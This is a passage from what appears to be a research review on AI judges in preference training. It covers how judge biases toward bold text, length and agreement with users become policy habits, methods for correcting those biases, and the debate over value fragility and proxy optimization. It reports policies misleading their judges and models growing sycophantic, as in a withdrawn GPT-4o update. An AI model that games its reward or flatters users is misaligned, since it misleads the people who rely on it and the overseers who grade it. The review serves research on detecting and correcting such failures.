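They also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This gap should shrink as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end, so they didn't indicate when to stop.

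### Standards that a policy can't persuade

Agreement with human labels looks more useful when something other than a language model decides whether the policy succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks on Android phones. People labelled 931 recorded attempts as successes or failures. The researchers then trained a 7B agent on each of four rewards, three from judges and one from a program that inspects the phone's state. That program also measured the trained agents' success.

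| Source of the reward | Accuracy against human labels | Best success rate, easy tasks | Final success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. The program had an advantage because it provided both the reward and the test, but the most accurate of the three judges also produced better agents than the other two.

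GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different mistakes. People agreed with 93.7% of GPT-5.2's success labels and 80.2% of Qwen's. False successes reward the agent for failing, so GPT-5.2's lower rate of them could explain why the agent trained with it did better on easy tasks. But that lead depends on choosing each agent's best checkpoint, and the two agents did equally well on the full set of tasks. Wang and colleagues call the difference suggestive. The computing time they report implies a single training run for each reward, so even the clearer differences could change if the training were repeated.

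*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge's rubric scores and overall rating with programs that check explicit requirements, such as a word limit, to produce the reward. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge, this raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 80.0% to 85.1%. All four policies trained on the combined reward improved on all five benchmarks. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 83.4 to 86.5 on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions. Programs do the scoring on IFEval, so misleading a judge can't produce that gain, though some of it may come from the programs in the reward. The same policy's largest gain, from 59.4 to 79.8, was on a creative-writing benchmark scored by a language model.

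Few of these studies asked people to assess the trained policies' answers, but two others did on a small scale. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models' recall of facts, with Qwen2.5-72B judging the answers. People checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge agreed with them on 95% of the answers from after training and never accepted an answer they rejected. A policy has little room to mislead a judge on factual questions with known answers, so this result may not extend to advice or creative writing.

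*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers a more subjective task, conversations in which a trained agent acts as a caregiver. The judge and the majority of human raters disagreed on 75 of about 400 comparisons. In 51 of these, people saw a tie and the judge picked a narrow winner. In the other 24, or 6.0% of all comparisons, they picked opposite winners. The judge's overall ranking of the systems still matched the human one. In some of the 24 reversals, the judge gave more credit for an explicit strategy and careful attention to safety, while people preferred a more natural reply.

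Even a small human check can catch a failure as widespread as the one Liu and colleagues found. If a policy misleads its judge on 3% of prompts, a random sample of 100 answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. A slight preference for clinical language over natural speech is much harder to detect this way, because no single answer looks wrong.

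## What training does to small systematic labelling errors

A judge's slight preference for one style may be invisible in any single answer but recur across thousands of labels. Training can amplify this preference, but does not always do so. In one experiment, biased labels on about 2% of the training pairs helped raise the share of answers with bold text from 0.4% to 27%. In other experiments, preference training left policies about as flattering as before, or less so.

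### How a tilt in the labels becomes a habit

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one opens with a compliment to the user, and the judge prefers that one 51.25% of the time. A developer would need about 6,400 such pairs to distinguish this preference from chance at two standard errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.5125/0.4875) = 0.05$. With the KL penalty from the Google study ($\tau \approx 0.053$), this gap multiplies the odds of an opening compliment by about 2.6. If the starting policy opened 30% of its answers with a compliment, the optimal policy would open a little over half of them that way. With a penalty 20 times as large, the share would be 31%.

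Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that have some feature, and $p'$ the share after training. Then

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over answers with the feature and $m_0$ the average over answers without it. The feature spreads if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$ and recedes if it is smaller. The factor $p(1-p)$ keeps the change small when the policy almost always or almost never shows the feature to begin with.

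When optimization is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average score. When optimization is strong, the highest scores dominate $m_1$ and $m_0$, and the direction can reverse. For example, suppose every flattering answer scores 1, while 95% of plain answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. At $\tau = 1$, $m_1$ is 2.7 and $m_0$ is 2.0, so flattery becomes more common. At $\tau = 0.5$, they are 7.4 and 21, so flattery becomes less common, because the policy has moved towards the few excellent plain answers. More optimization therefore does not always increase bias. The rule assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

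### Bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced formatting bias from the judge to the finished policy. They first gave judges pairs of answers identical except for formatting. An unbiased judge would choose the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it 89.5% of the time for bold text, 86.8% for emojis and 75.8% for lists, counting each tie as half a win.

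They then measured how few biased labels a reward model needs to pick up such a preference. They removed the pairs containing the relevant formatting from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. They added a small number of pairs to this clean dataset. In each added pair, the better answer had the formatting and the worse one was the same text without it.

| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
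|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

In the rows from 0.14% to 0.70%, the two columns come from separate reward models, each trained with only one kind of biased pair. The experiment is close to a worst case because the added pairs differed only in formatting and the researchers had already deleted every pair that might have contradicted them. In ordinary data, a judge's preference for bold text competes with other reasons for choosing an answer.

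An accuracy test would hardly detect a bias towards bold text. In RewardBench, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues used, at most 0.13% of pairs in any category had bold text only in the worse answer, so a reward model that always preferred bold text would lose at most that much accuracy to its bias.

Finally, they trained policies against the reward model with both biases. All runs started from the same SFT model, which rarely used bold text, and used about 60,000 prompts. In offline DPO, the reward model labelled one batch of the SFT model's answers. Iterative DPO had three rounds, and in each round the reward model labelled new answers from the latest policy.

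| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

A developer tracking AlpacaEval scores would have seen them rise steadily. Some of that rise may come from formatting, since GPT-4 is the judge there too and the benchmark corrects only for length.

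The added pairs can't explain all of the growth in formatting, because policies used more of it even when the reward model was trained without any formatted pairs. Ordinary preference data can evidently increase formatting as much as deliberately biased data. Two models that other groups had trained from the same SFT model, with reward models built on larger preference datasets, used bold text in 41.5% and 7.9% of their answers and lists in 48.7% and 57.4%.

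Best-of-n had a milder effect. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a Llama 3 chat model that already used plenty of formatting. Selecting with the doubly biased reward model raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### Length

A policy can make any answer longer. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, the answers people preferred on Chatbot Arena were on average 20% longer than the ones they rejected, and the answers GPT-4 preferred on AlpacaEval were 36% longer. The difference was only 13% in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled, perhaps because it had to rate instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately. The datasets contain different answers, so these figures don't isolate the effect of GPT-4's instructions.

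The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm modestly preferred longer answers, and best-of-16 selection roughly doubled answer length. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of RLHF's improvement in their evaluations.

Researchers have corrected for length in training as well as in evaluation. Some methods subtract a length penalty from the reward, and others add a length term to the DPO loss. But a preference for longer answers is only partly an error. Some long answers contain padding and some contain details the user needed, and a uniform penalty discourages both.

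### Sycophancy in the labels

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The usual explanation is that it comes from the labels. As Shapira and colleagues recount, a study led by Mrinank Sharma found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this tilt in three datasets of human preferences. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user's claim, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the claim was valid. In a check on 299 answers, it matched the human majority 92% of the time on whether the agreement was inappropriate.

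| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Tilt | Tilt on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This tilt is larger than in the compliments example, but much of it is not an error, because people in all three datasets preferred agreement when the user's factual claim was correct. The last column is a better measure of the harmful part, and there even the direction of the preference differs between datasets. Community Alignment collected its labels from annotators in five countries to study diverse values, and those annotators slightly preferred answers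 that challenged a bad moral claim.

An AI judge's instructions can give it a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that might lead a judge to reward agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value they wrote one grading rubric that emphasized it and another that suppressed it, then trained Llama 3.2 3B against the rubrics with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, policies trained with the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed ones. The effect is small, given that the values were chosen to produce it. Because the comparison is between trained policies, it does not show how far either kind moved from the starting model.

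### Sycophancy in reward models

A bias in the labels matters only if the reward model learns it. Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models trained on human preferences, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The two groups of answers were generated with different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect a more encouraging tone in the agreeing answers.

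On most questions, the reward favoured the correction. The researchers split the questions by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-n sampling to a separate SFT model. As $n$ increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. An average over all the questions would have hidden both changes. A version of the SFT model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall.

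OpenAI met the problem in a deployed product, GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. In April 2025 it withdrew an update after the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). OpenAI said in its account of the incident that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The case is not a controlled test of user feedback because OpenAI changed several things at once. The ratings also came from people, not an AI judge.

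The person who gives a thumbs rating also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, but they did not test it. They reason that a user with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater may not share the belief.

### Policies that did not become more sycophantic

Several openly documented models let researchers check what preference training did at each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three of them. The tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under repeated rebuttals, how often it echoes the user's opinions, and how often it flatters or indulges people who ask for advice. The arrows run from the SFT model to the model after preference training:

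| Model | Abandons correct answers | Echoes opinions | Indulges the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Sycophancy rose by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine comparisons, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The SFT models were already about as sycophantic as the finished ones, and Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the behaviour comes from pretraining and the example answers in SFT.

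The averages hide some real increases in sycophancy. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on opinions doubles the odds of echoing the user, and a score that starts so high cannot rise much further. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests. This fits Blank and colleagues' finding that its preference data teaches the model to give in, although they measured a much bigger increase. They challenged the model with a single mild objection, while Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the SFT model already gave in to these most of the time.

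Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a change in such rates can mislead. A model abandons its answer only if the user's objection outweighs its lead over the alternative. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the model gives to its own answer and $p(x)$ the probability of the answer that the user suggests. The lead is

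$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(x)$$

and the effect of the user's suggestion, which they call the push, is the amount by which it reduces this gap. Post-training made every model they studied more confident, multiplying its lead over the runner-up by between two and twenty. A more confident model changes its answer less often even if it gives the user's opinion exactly as much weight as before. A falling rate of sycophancy can therefore overstate the improvement.

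They therefore compared answers that the models had similar confidence in. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained model changed its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from. The effect of each training stage depended on the recipe. In Tülu 3, the SFT model changed its answers the most in every confidence band, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose with SFT, DPO and the final stage.

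### Correcting a bias that the developer can name

If a developer knows which feature a judge overrates, the reward model can learn that feature separately. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model whose score is the sum of two parts, quality and formatting. An extra term in the loss penalizes any correlation between the quality part and the amount of formatting, so the developer can drop the formatting part afterwards. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, while accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat prompts rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. Deleting the pairs with formatting also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy on those prompts dropped to 64.4%.

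For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. It applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, and its size is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \tau \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty is zero where training would reduce sycophancy anyway, and elsewhere it keeps the sycophancy rate at its starting level. To apply it, the developer needs a detector that recognizes both false claims and agreement with them. The policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a false claim through omission. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty.

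### Choosing which labels people should check

Often the developer doesn't know what the judge gets wrong. *RLTHF* uses a reward model to look for labels that are likely to be wrong. An AI judge first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. *RLTHF* then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels. Where agreement is strong, the label is usually right. Labels near the bottom of the ranking conflict with patterns the reward model has learned from the rest of the data, and are more often wrong. People label pairs from near the bottom, and the next reward model trains on their labels, each repeated several times, together with the AI labels that seem most likely to be right. After up to five rounds, the last reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

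Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the resulting policies with the SFT model, giving these win rates:

| Source of labels | Dialogue, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI judge, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| AI judge, with people labelling selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

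People labelled 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs in both mixed conditions, so the advantage over random checking comes from which pairs were chosen and how the method uses the labels. The judge's mistakes that mattered were evidently concentrated in a part of the data that a reward model can identify, but the reward model could not correct them without human labels. Accuracy on the dialogue data went from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds without human labels, compared with 87.7% with them.

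The policy's win over the all-human policy is more surprising. The researchers attribute it to cleaner data, because human labels also contain errors and their method leaves out doubtful pairs when training the reward model. The all-human policy also learned directly from individual people's choices, while the other policy learned from a reward model that had averaged over many such choices. Training a reward model on the human data and using it to relabel that data would have shown how much this averaging contributes. The only rater was a language model, so the result is also weak evidence of whether people would prefer the policy.

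Selecting suspicious pairs works well for finding a judge's inconsistent errors but poorly for finding its consistent ones, which optimization exploits most, because the method flags labels that conflict with the general pattern. If a judge always prefers answers with invented quotations, as in the earlier example with 90.5% agreement, that preference is part of the pattern. The reward model learns it, so the mislabelled pairs rise to the top of the ranking and the procedure treats them as safe. People check only a small sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the data.

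### Estimating the judge's bias from a random sample

Xia and colleagues avoid this blind spot by comparing the judge with people on an ordinary sample of pairs. Their first method, debiased DPO (DDPO), uses $N$ pairs with only an AI label $\hat z$ and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with both an AI label and a human label $z$. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair, the corrected loss is

$$\hat L = \frac1N\sum_{\text{AI only}} \ell(\hat z)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{both}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat z)-\ell(z)\big]$$

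The second sum estimates how much the judge's mistakes distort the first. The weight $w$ adjusts for any difference between the models that wrote the two sets of answers. It is the probability of a pair of answers under the model that wrote the AI-labelled set, divided by the pair's probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled set.

When the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it equals the policy's current preference for the person's choice over the judge's, so each disputed pair pushes the policy towards the person's choice. In the example of the invented quotations, the judge and the person would disagree on about 95 of every 1,000 human-labelled pairs, and all of those pairs would push the policy away from the quotations. The method doesn't require a hypothesis about what the judge gets wrong.

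The push on a disputed pair never levels off, so a very flexible policy could keep lowering the loss by memorizing those pairs. The proof rules this out by assuming bounded rewards and a policy class of limited complexity $v$. It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that no relevant answer has a vanishing probability. Ignoring constants and the KL coefficient, the loss in true reward is then at most of order

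$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}$$

plus a term for errors in the weights. Here $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. In this bound, a high agreement rate is valuable even if the remaining errors are systematic. With 90% agreement, each human label does the work of ten, and with 62% agreement it does the work of 2.6.

The DDPO correction nearly matched the original human labels in the experiments with random flips, but those experiments give little evidence about systematic bias. A more realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B as the judge and Qwen3-30B in place of people. Uncorrected training on the mixture of their labels gave a win rate of 72.3%, DDPO gave 79.1%, and the larger model's labels alone gave 83.7%. DDPO therefore recovered 87% of the possible gain over SFT. In the random-flip experiments, people had relabelled a random fifth of the same dataset, which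 made the weights equal to one. This left the hardest part of the method untested, since the probability ratios for long answers can vary enormously.

Their second method, DIPO, does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates how often people would prefer the current policy's answers to the starting policy's, and training raises that estimate. The judge supplies a first estimate from fresh answers, and the human-labelled pairs supply a correction. In simplified form,

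$$\hat P = \hat P_{\text{judge}} - \frac1n\sum_{\text{both}} w_\pi\,(\hat z - z)$$

where the labels are 1 if the first answer wins and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_\pi$ is large for pairs that resemble a comparison between the current policy and the starting one. As the policy changes, the correction therefore concentrates on the judge's mistakes about the kind of answer that the policy now writes. The theory also tolerates some inaccuracy, because errors in the preference estimates and in the answer probabilities affect the main bias term only through their product.

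In a test on film reviews, where the goal was positive sentiment, DIPO raised the win rate over SFT from 79.9% to 87.4%. Training on correct labels throughout gave 96.4%. With a real judge that agreed with the stronger model on 78% of pairs, DIPO raised the win rate only from 77.6% to 79.0%, or to 82.4% when the researchers gave the human labels extra weight.

Both methods can correct only the mistakes that the human-labelled sample contains. If one answer in 1,000 has an invented quotation, a sample of 1,000 pairs will include about two pairs in which only one answer has the flaw. If the policy began to invent quotations regularly, DIPO would have to give those two pairs very large weights. Its theory assumes that such large weights are never needed, and in practice the algorithm caps them.

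### Consistency, ease and pressure

Training amplifies a labelling bias only if the bias is consistent, because labels that favour opposite behaviours cancel out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubrics reliably raised sycophancy only when the researchers had selected values for that purpose. With randomly sampled values, some rubrics raised it and others lowered it. AlpacaFarm's random label flips also did harm, but they didn't consistently favour any behaviour that a policy could learn.

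The policy must also be able to produce the favoured feature easily. In Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO run, bold text became about 70 times as common, while accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 76.9% to 80.5%. A policy can add bold text to any answer, but it can't become better at mathematics just because the reward model prefers correct answers. Even an easy feature must appear in the sampled answers before training can reinforce it. The SFT model used bold text in 0.37% of its answers, so with five samples per prompt, fewer than 2% of prompts would have had a bold answer for the reward model to choose. That may be why offline DPO reached only 4.2%. Iterative DPO sampled again from a policy that already used bold text more often, so each round had more bold answers to reinforce.

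How much a bias in the labels changes the model depends on the training method. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3's SFT model only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with DPO. Six methods that also train the policy away from the rejected answers raised it at least as much as the original DPO run. However, methods that amplify a bias less can also produce a weaker model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, offline DPO kept bold text to 4.2% of answers, but its policy won 21.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 33.1% for the iterative version.

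## What an agreement rate shows about whether human values have been specified

Training can turn a slight error in a judge's preferences into a common habit of the trained model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier raised the much more extreme worry that human values have many parts, and that an AI lacking just one could make the future worthless. Language models now judge outcomes much as people do, and since 2023 alignment researchers have argued about how far this answers Yudkowsky's worry.

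### The argument that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, the dislike of repeating the same thing. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, though he doesn't think this is true of every value.

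The essay argues from examples of minds powerful enough to shape the whole future, so it does not show that a chat model trained on slightly incomplete preferences would write worthless answers. But a judge can get one value completely wrong and still have a high agreement rate if that value seldom decides a comparison, as in the example of the invented quotations.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

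Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) claims that GPT-4 showed that part of the problem is easier than MIRI had suggested. One of his examples is a parable by Yudkowsky in which someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. GPT-4 generally does what the user meant, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

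Barnett describes the "value identification problem" as specifying an explicit function whose verdicts on outcomes match those of ordinary people. He considers a function adequate if it is "about as good as humans", and he left open whether any AI would care about maximizing it. Many readers mistakenly thought he was accusing MIRI of believing that AI would fail to understand people, which he later blamed on his own careless wording. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, but a developer can ask GPT-4 for a verdict and use it.

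An AI judge is a function of this kind for written answers. In the comments under the post, Barnett says that a good reward model basically requires solving value specification. Agreement rates are therefore fairly direct evidence for his claim, though only for outcomes that a judge can read.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks getting a particular target into an AI's preferences is much harder than prediction, and that the complexity of human values matters because it adds to this difficulty. He said better prediction helps with alignment about as much as smoother ball bearings help with building a perpetual motion machine.

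Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language so early, but he did not think this made alignment much easier. He pointed out that a developer could also get human moral judgments by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. He asked what a machine would add, and suggested that it might produce enormous numbers of new judgments without the need to hire thousands of people. RLAIF depends on this ability, so the phone call is a poor analogy for a judge used in training. However, the extra judgments repeat the judge's systematic errors.

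Nate Soares, a third MIRI researcher, objected that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough. He thinks the hard part of specifying values is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that ordinary people cannot do this directly either. Barnett considers this a much higher standard than the one in the burning building example, since common sense is enough to carry someone out safely. He asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who gained godlike power would destroy the world. A commenter, Vaniver, answered "probably yes", adding that someone moral and intelligent enough might not, but that it was unclear how moral and intelligent they would have to be.

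### Three claims that high agreement might support

The two sides were often defending different claims. When developers train a policy on a judge's verdicts, the claims come apart as follows:

| Claim | Positions in the exchange | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can describe what people prefer | Barnett asserts it, and MIRI's researchers mostly accept it | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
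| The judge's scores stay right on answers chosen to score well | Soares doubts it, and Barnett expects some failures | People's ratings of heavily optimized answers |
| A policy trained on the scores adopts people's preferences | Yudkowsky considers this the hard part, and Barnett leaves it open | The policy's behaviour in unfamiliar situations |

An agreement rate measures whether the judge can describe people's preferences, and only for answers like those in the test. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* describes a similar test formally. Researchers have limited the probability that an AI's value function $\hat V$ differs from the human one $V$ by more than a set tolerance on sampled states of the world. In symbols, this is roughly

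$$\Pr_{s\sim D}\big(|\hat V(s)-V(s)|>\varepsilon\big)\le\delta$$

where $D$ is the distribution the states come from, $\varepsilon$ the tolerance and $\delta$ the limit on the probability. The condition says nothing about how large the error can be in the remaining share $\delta$ of cases, and an optimizer that looks for the highest $\hat V$ may end up there.

Barnett accepts that optimizing a human-level specification "to the extreme" might produce strange failures, and that superintelligent AI would need more work on oversight. How much such failures matter depends on what the AI can do. David Krueger, another participant, pointed out that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit any difference between its values and people's.

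Participants also meant different things by "human values". Some meant what people say they want when asked, while MIRI's researchers meant something closer to what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An agreement rate can only measure a match with what people say they want. If raters prefer a flattering answer that they would reject on reflection, a judge that also picks it counts as correct.

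### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives the strongest formal support for the view that agreement overstates a judge's adequacy. Its model has $L$ attributes that people value, and human utility $U$ rises with each of them. An agent maximizes a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy must be at its lowest possible value in that state, because otherwise the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

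Their example is a system that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, none of which can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer specifies only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18. If the system raises the first two together and cuts the other two together as resources run out, utility rises to 20 when all four reach 5. But revenue and engagement can still increase, so the system continues until the attributes are at 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

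The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The set of possible states with utility above any given level must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. The agent must push the proxy to its limit, and nobody may change the proxy along the way. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, gave the rough summary that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. Whether such a region exists for a chat model's answers has to be tested empirically.

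Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee harm. If the four attributes in the recommender example all start at 3, fully optimizing the incomplete proxy raises utility from 12 to 14.1. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although optimizing a proxy can do harm with such functions too.

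Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. In the recommender example, utility cannot exceed 17.3 when one attribute is at zero, so a starting utility of 18 meets the condition but a starting utility of 12 does not. Like the original theorem, this result applies to the long run and can't be used to predict how soon the decline begins.

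A defender of AI judges can reply that these proxies ignore an attribute completely, whereas a language model reads the whole answer and is more likely to give an attribute too little weight. Underweighting can do much less harm than omission. If the proxy in the recommender example gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight, the system would end with a utility of 19.0, which is 95% of the best possible. Yudkowsky's picture is closer to one in which overall value is the product of the attributes, so losing any one of them leaves no value. Even then, half weights would preserve 64% of the best possible value, while omitting the two attributes would leave none.

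Some judges do omit things people value, though. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiment, the same opening line kept recurring, and the judge had no way to notice the repetition. This is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, which would repeat one experience over and over.

### Noise, near-ties and limited optimization

A low agreement rate can also make a judge look worse than it is. People disagree with one another, so even a judge that always gives the majority view falls short of 100%, and many pairs have no clearly better answer. In the course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and asks which is better. A judge that picks the less popular poem has not misunderstood human values. If people are evenly split on 40% of pairs and the judge is right on 95% of the rest,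 its agreement rate is only 77%, though it makes a clear mistake on only 3% of all pairs.

Sceptics of agreement rates can reply that noise also hides serious errors, and that training can make a model show more of any feature the judge consistently favours when two responses are nearly tied.

A judge with serious blind spots may still be good enough if training stays close to its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result of this kind. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

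$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Suppose that the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, weighted as people weight them, and that the agent wastes nothing. Then any increase in the proxy also increases true utility, as long as the agent stays near the starting state. In the recommender example, sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. Revenue and engagement start lowest, so they are the right attributes to specify until all four reach 5, where the system should stop. In more complicated cases, people can extend the gains by updating the proxy as the state changes.

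Without the assumption about waste, the agent might sacrifice a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

The KL penalty, early stopping and fresh labels are rough counterparts to these safeguards in preference training. But Neth points out that choosing a new proxy at the right moment requires measuring the attributes the old one left out, and people usually use a proxy because they can't measure those attributes. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse, which requires only a sense of whether they are improving or declining. Even that can be hard to get from another model, as shown by the policies that misled a stronger judge. A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that a policy has stayed close to the original model in every way that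 matters, since the policy can still give rare answers with extreme scores.

The more strongly outputs are optimized against a judge, the better the judge therefore needs to be. When a judge is used to choose the best of a few drafts and its disagreements with human labels are mostly over near-ties, its agreement rate probably understates its value. Vaniver argued that GPT-4's "pretty good" grasp of human preferences won't be good enough as AI becomes more capable and has more influence on the world.

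### Whether the policy adopts the preferences

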